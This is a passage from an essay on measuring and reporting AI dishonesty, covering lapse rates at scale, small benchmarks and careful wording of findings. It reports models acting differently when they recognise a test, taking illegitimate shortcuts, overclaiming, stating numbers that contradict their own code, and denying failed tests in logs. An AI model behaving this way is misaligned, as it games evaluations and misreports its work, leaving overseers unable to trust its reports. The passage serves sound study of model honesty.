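Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in one test environment. Adding a single line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The results are tentative, and taking a shortcut isn't lying. But peralice also found that, across a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about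 a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 yet seemed to lie and overclaim about as much. In some runs it stated numbers that differed from the ones in its own code. Cheating therefore seems able to fall sharply without a similar fall in lying about one's work, even though the two are closely related.

The same problem appears in Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that in 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether the rates from such an audit are too low, or by how much.

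### One lapse in 10,000 answers

Suppose a model lapses on one answer in 10,000 and gives a billion answers a day. It would then lapse 100,000 times a day. If one lapse in a thousand led someone to make a harmful decision, that would mean a hundred harmful decisions a day.

A single user would hardly notice the lapses. Someone who receives ten answers a day would meet one about every thousand days, and 99.9% of ten-answer conversations would contain none. Halving the rate would extend this user's wait to about two thousand days and prevent 50,000 lapses a day across all users. Regulators and developers therefore have good reason to care about the rate, even though it gives a user almost no reason to doubt any particular answer.

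A person with the same rate would seem admirably honest. An engineer who answered fifty questions a day would lapse about once in two hundred days. Twenty million such engineers would answer a billion questions a day and, like the model, produce 100,000 lapses. The total therefore doesn't make the model less honest than the engineers. But a company can raise or lower the model's rate everywhere by changing one set of weights, which nobody can do with 20 million engineers.

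Lapses may also be concentrated on one subject. If a million of the billion daily questions were about failed tests and all the lapses occurred there, one in ten answers to those questions would be false. A user deciding whether to trust a particular reply would do better to find the lapse rate for that kind of question or, in the test-log example, to open the log.

Tosato and colleagues warn that rare but extreme responses could become dangerous across millions of interactions. Ordinary benchmarks are too small to find them. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 private examples and ranks models by their 95% confidence intervals, which is sensible for comparing models that lie 30% and 50% of the time. But if a model told no lies in 500 independent trials, the usual bound of 3/n would put its rate at probably below 0.6%, which still allows up to six million lies a day if it gives a billion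 answers.

### Three ways to word the finding

"The model lies" is true of any model that has lied, if the word "lies" applies to models at all. But the sentence doesn't specify how often the model lies, so readers will assume a rate. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has pointed out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" even though about 99% don't, because the danger makes a rare property worth mentioning. "The model lies" can serve as a similar warning. Someone who thinks it describes the model's usual behavior will expect far more than one false answer in 10,000, and may also assume an intention to deceive that nobody has established.

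On an account like Fleeson's, a model with a lapse rate of one in 10,000 can still be honest. But calling it honest encourages readers to trust it in situations that nobody has tested, and a model can answer neutral questions truthfully and still lie under pressure, as many did on MASK. Readers who share Miller's view will also take the description as a claim about the model's motives.

Reporting a rate along with its conditions avoids both problems. For the test-log example, a researcher might write: "In 10,000 draws at temperature 1 without truncation, from one fixed prompt whose log showed a failed test, the model denied the failure 98 times (1.0%, 95% interval 0.8% to 1.2%). When every test had passed, it falsely reported a failure in 2 of 10,000 draws." The second result is the baseline. A full report would add the model's version and the exact prompt so that others could repeat the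 test.

Such a sentence is too long for a headline, and it covers only one question. A broader claim needs a wider sample. Researchers could, for example, test a few hundred kinds of question, both with and without giving the model a reason to lie, and report the worst rates beside the average. A journalist with room for ten words can still write "denied about one failed test in a hundred", which keeps the number and the main condition.
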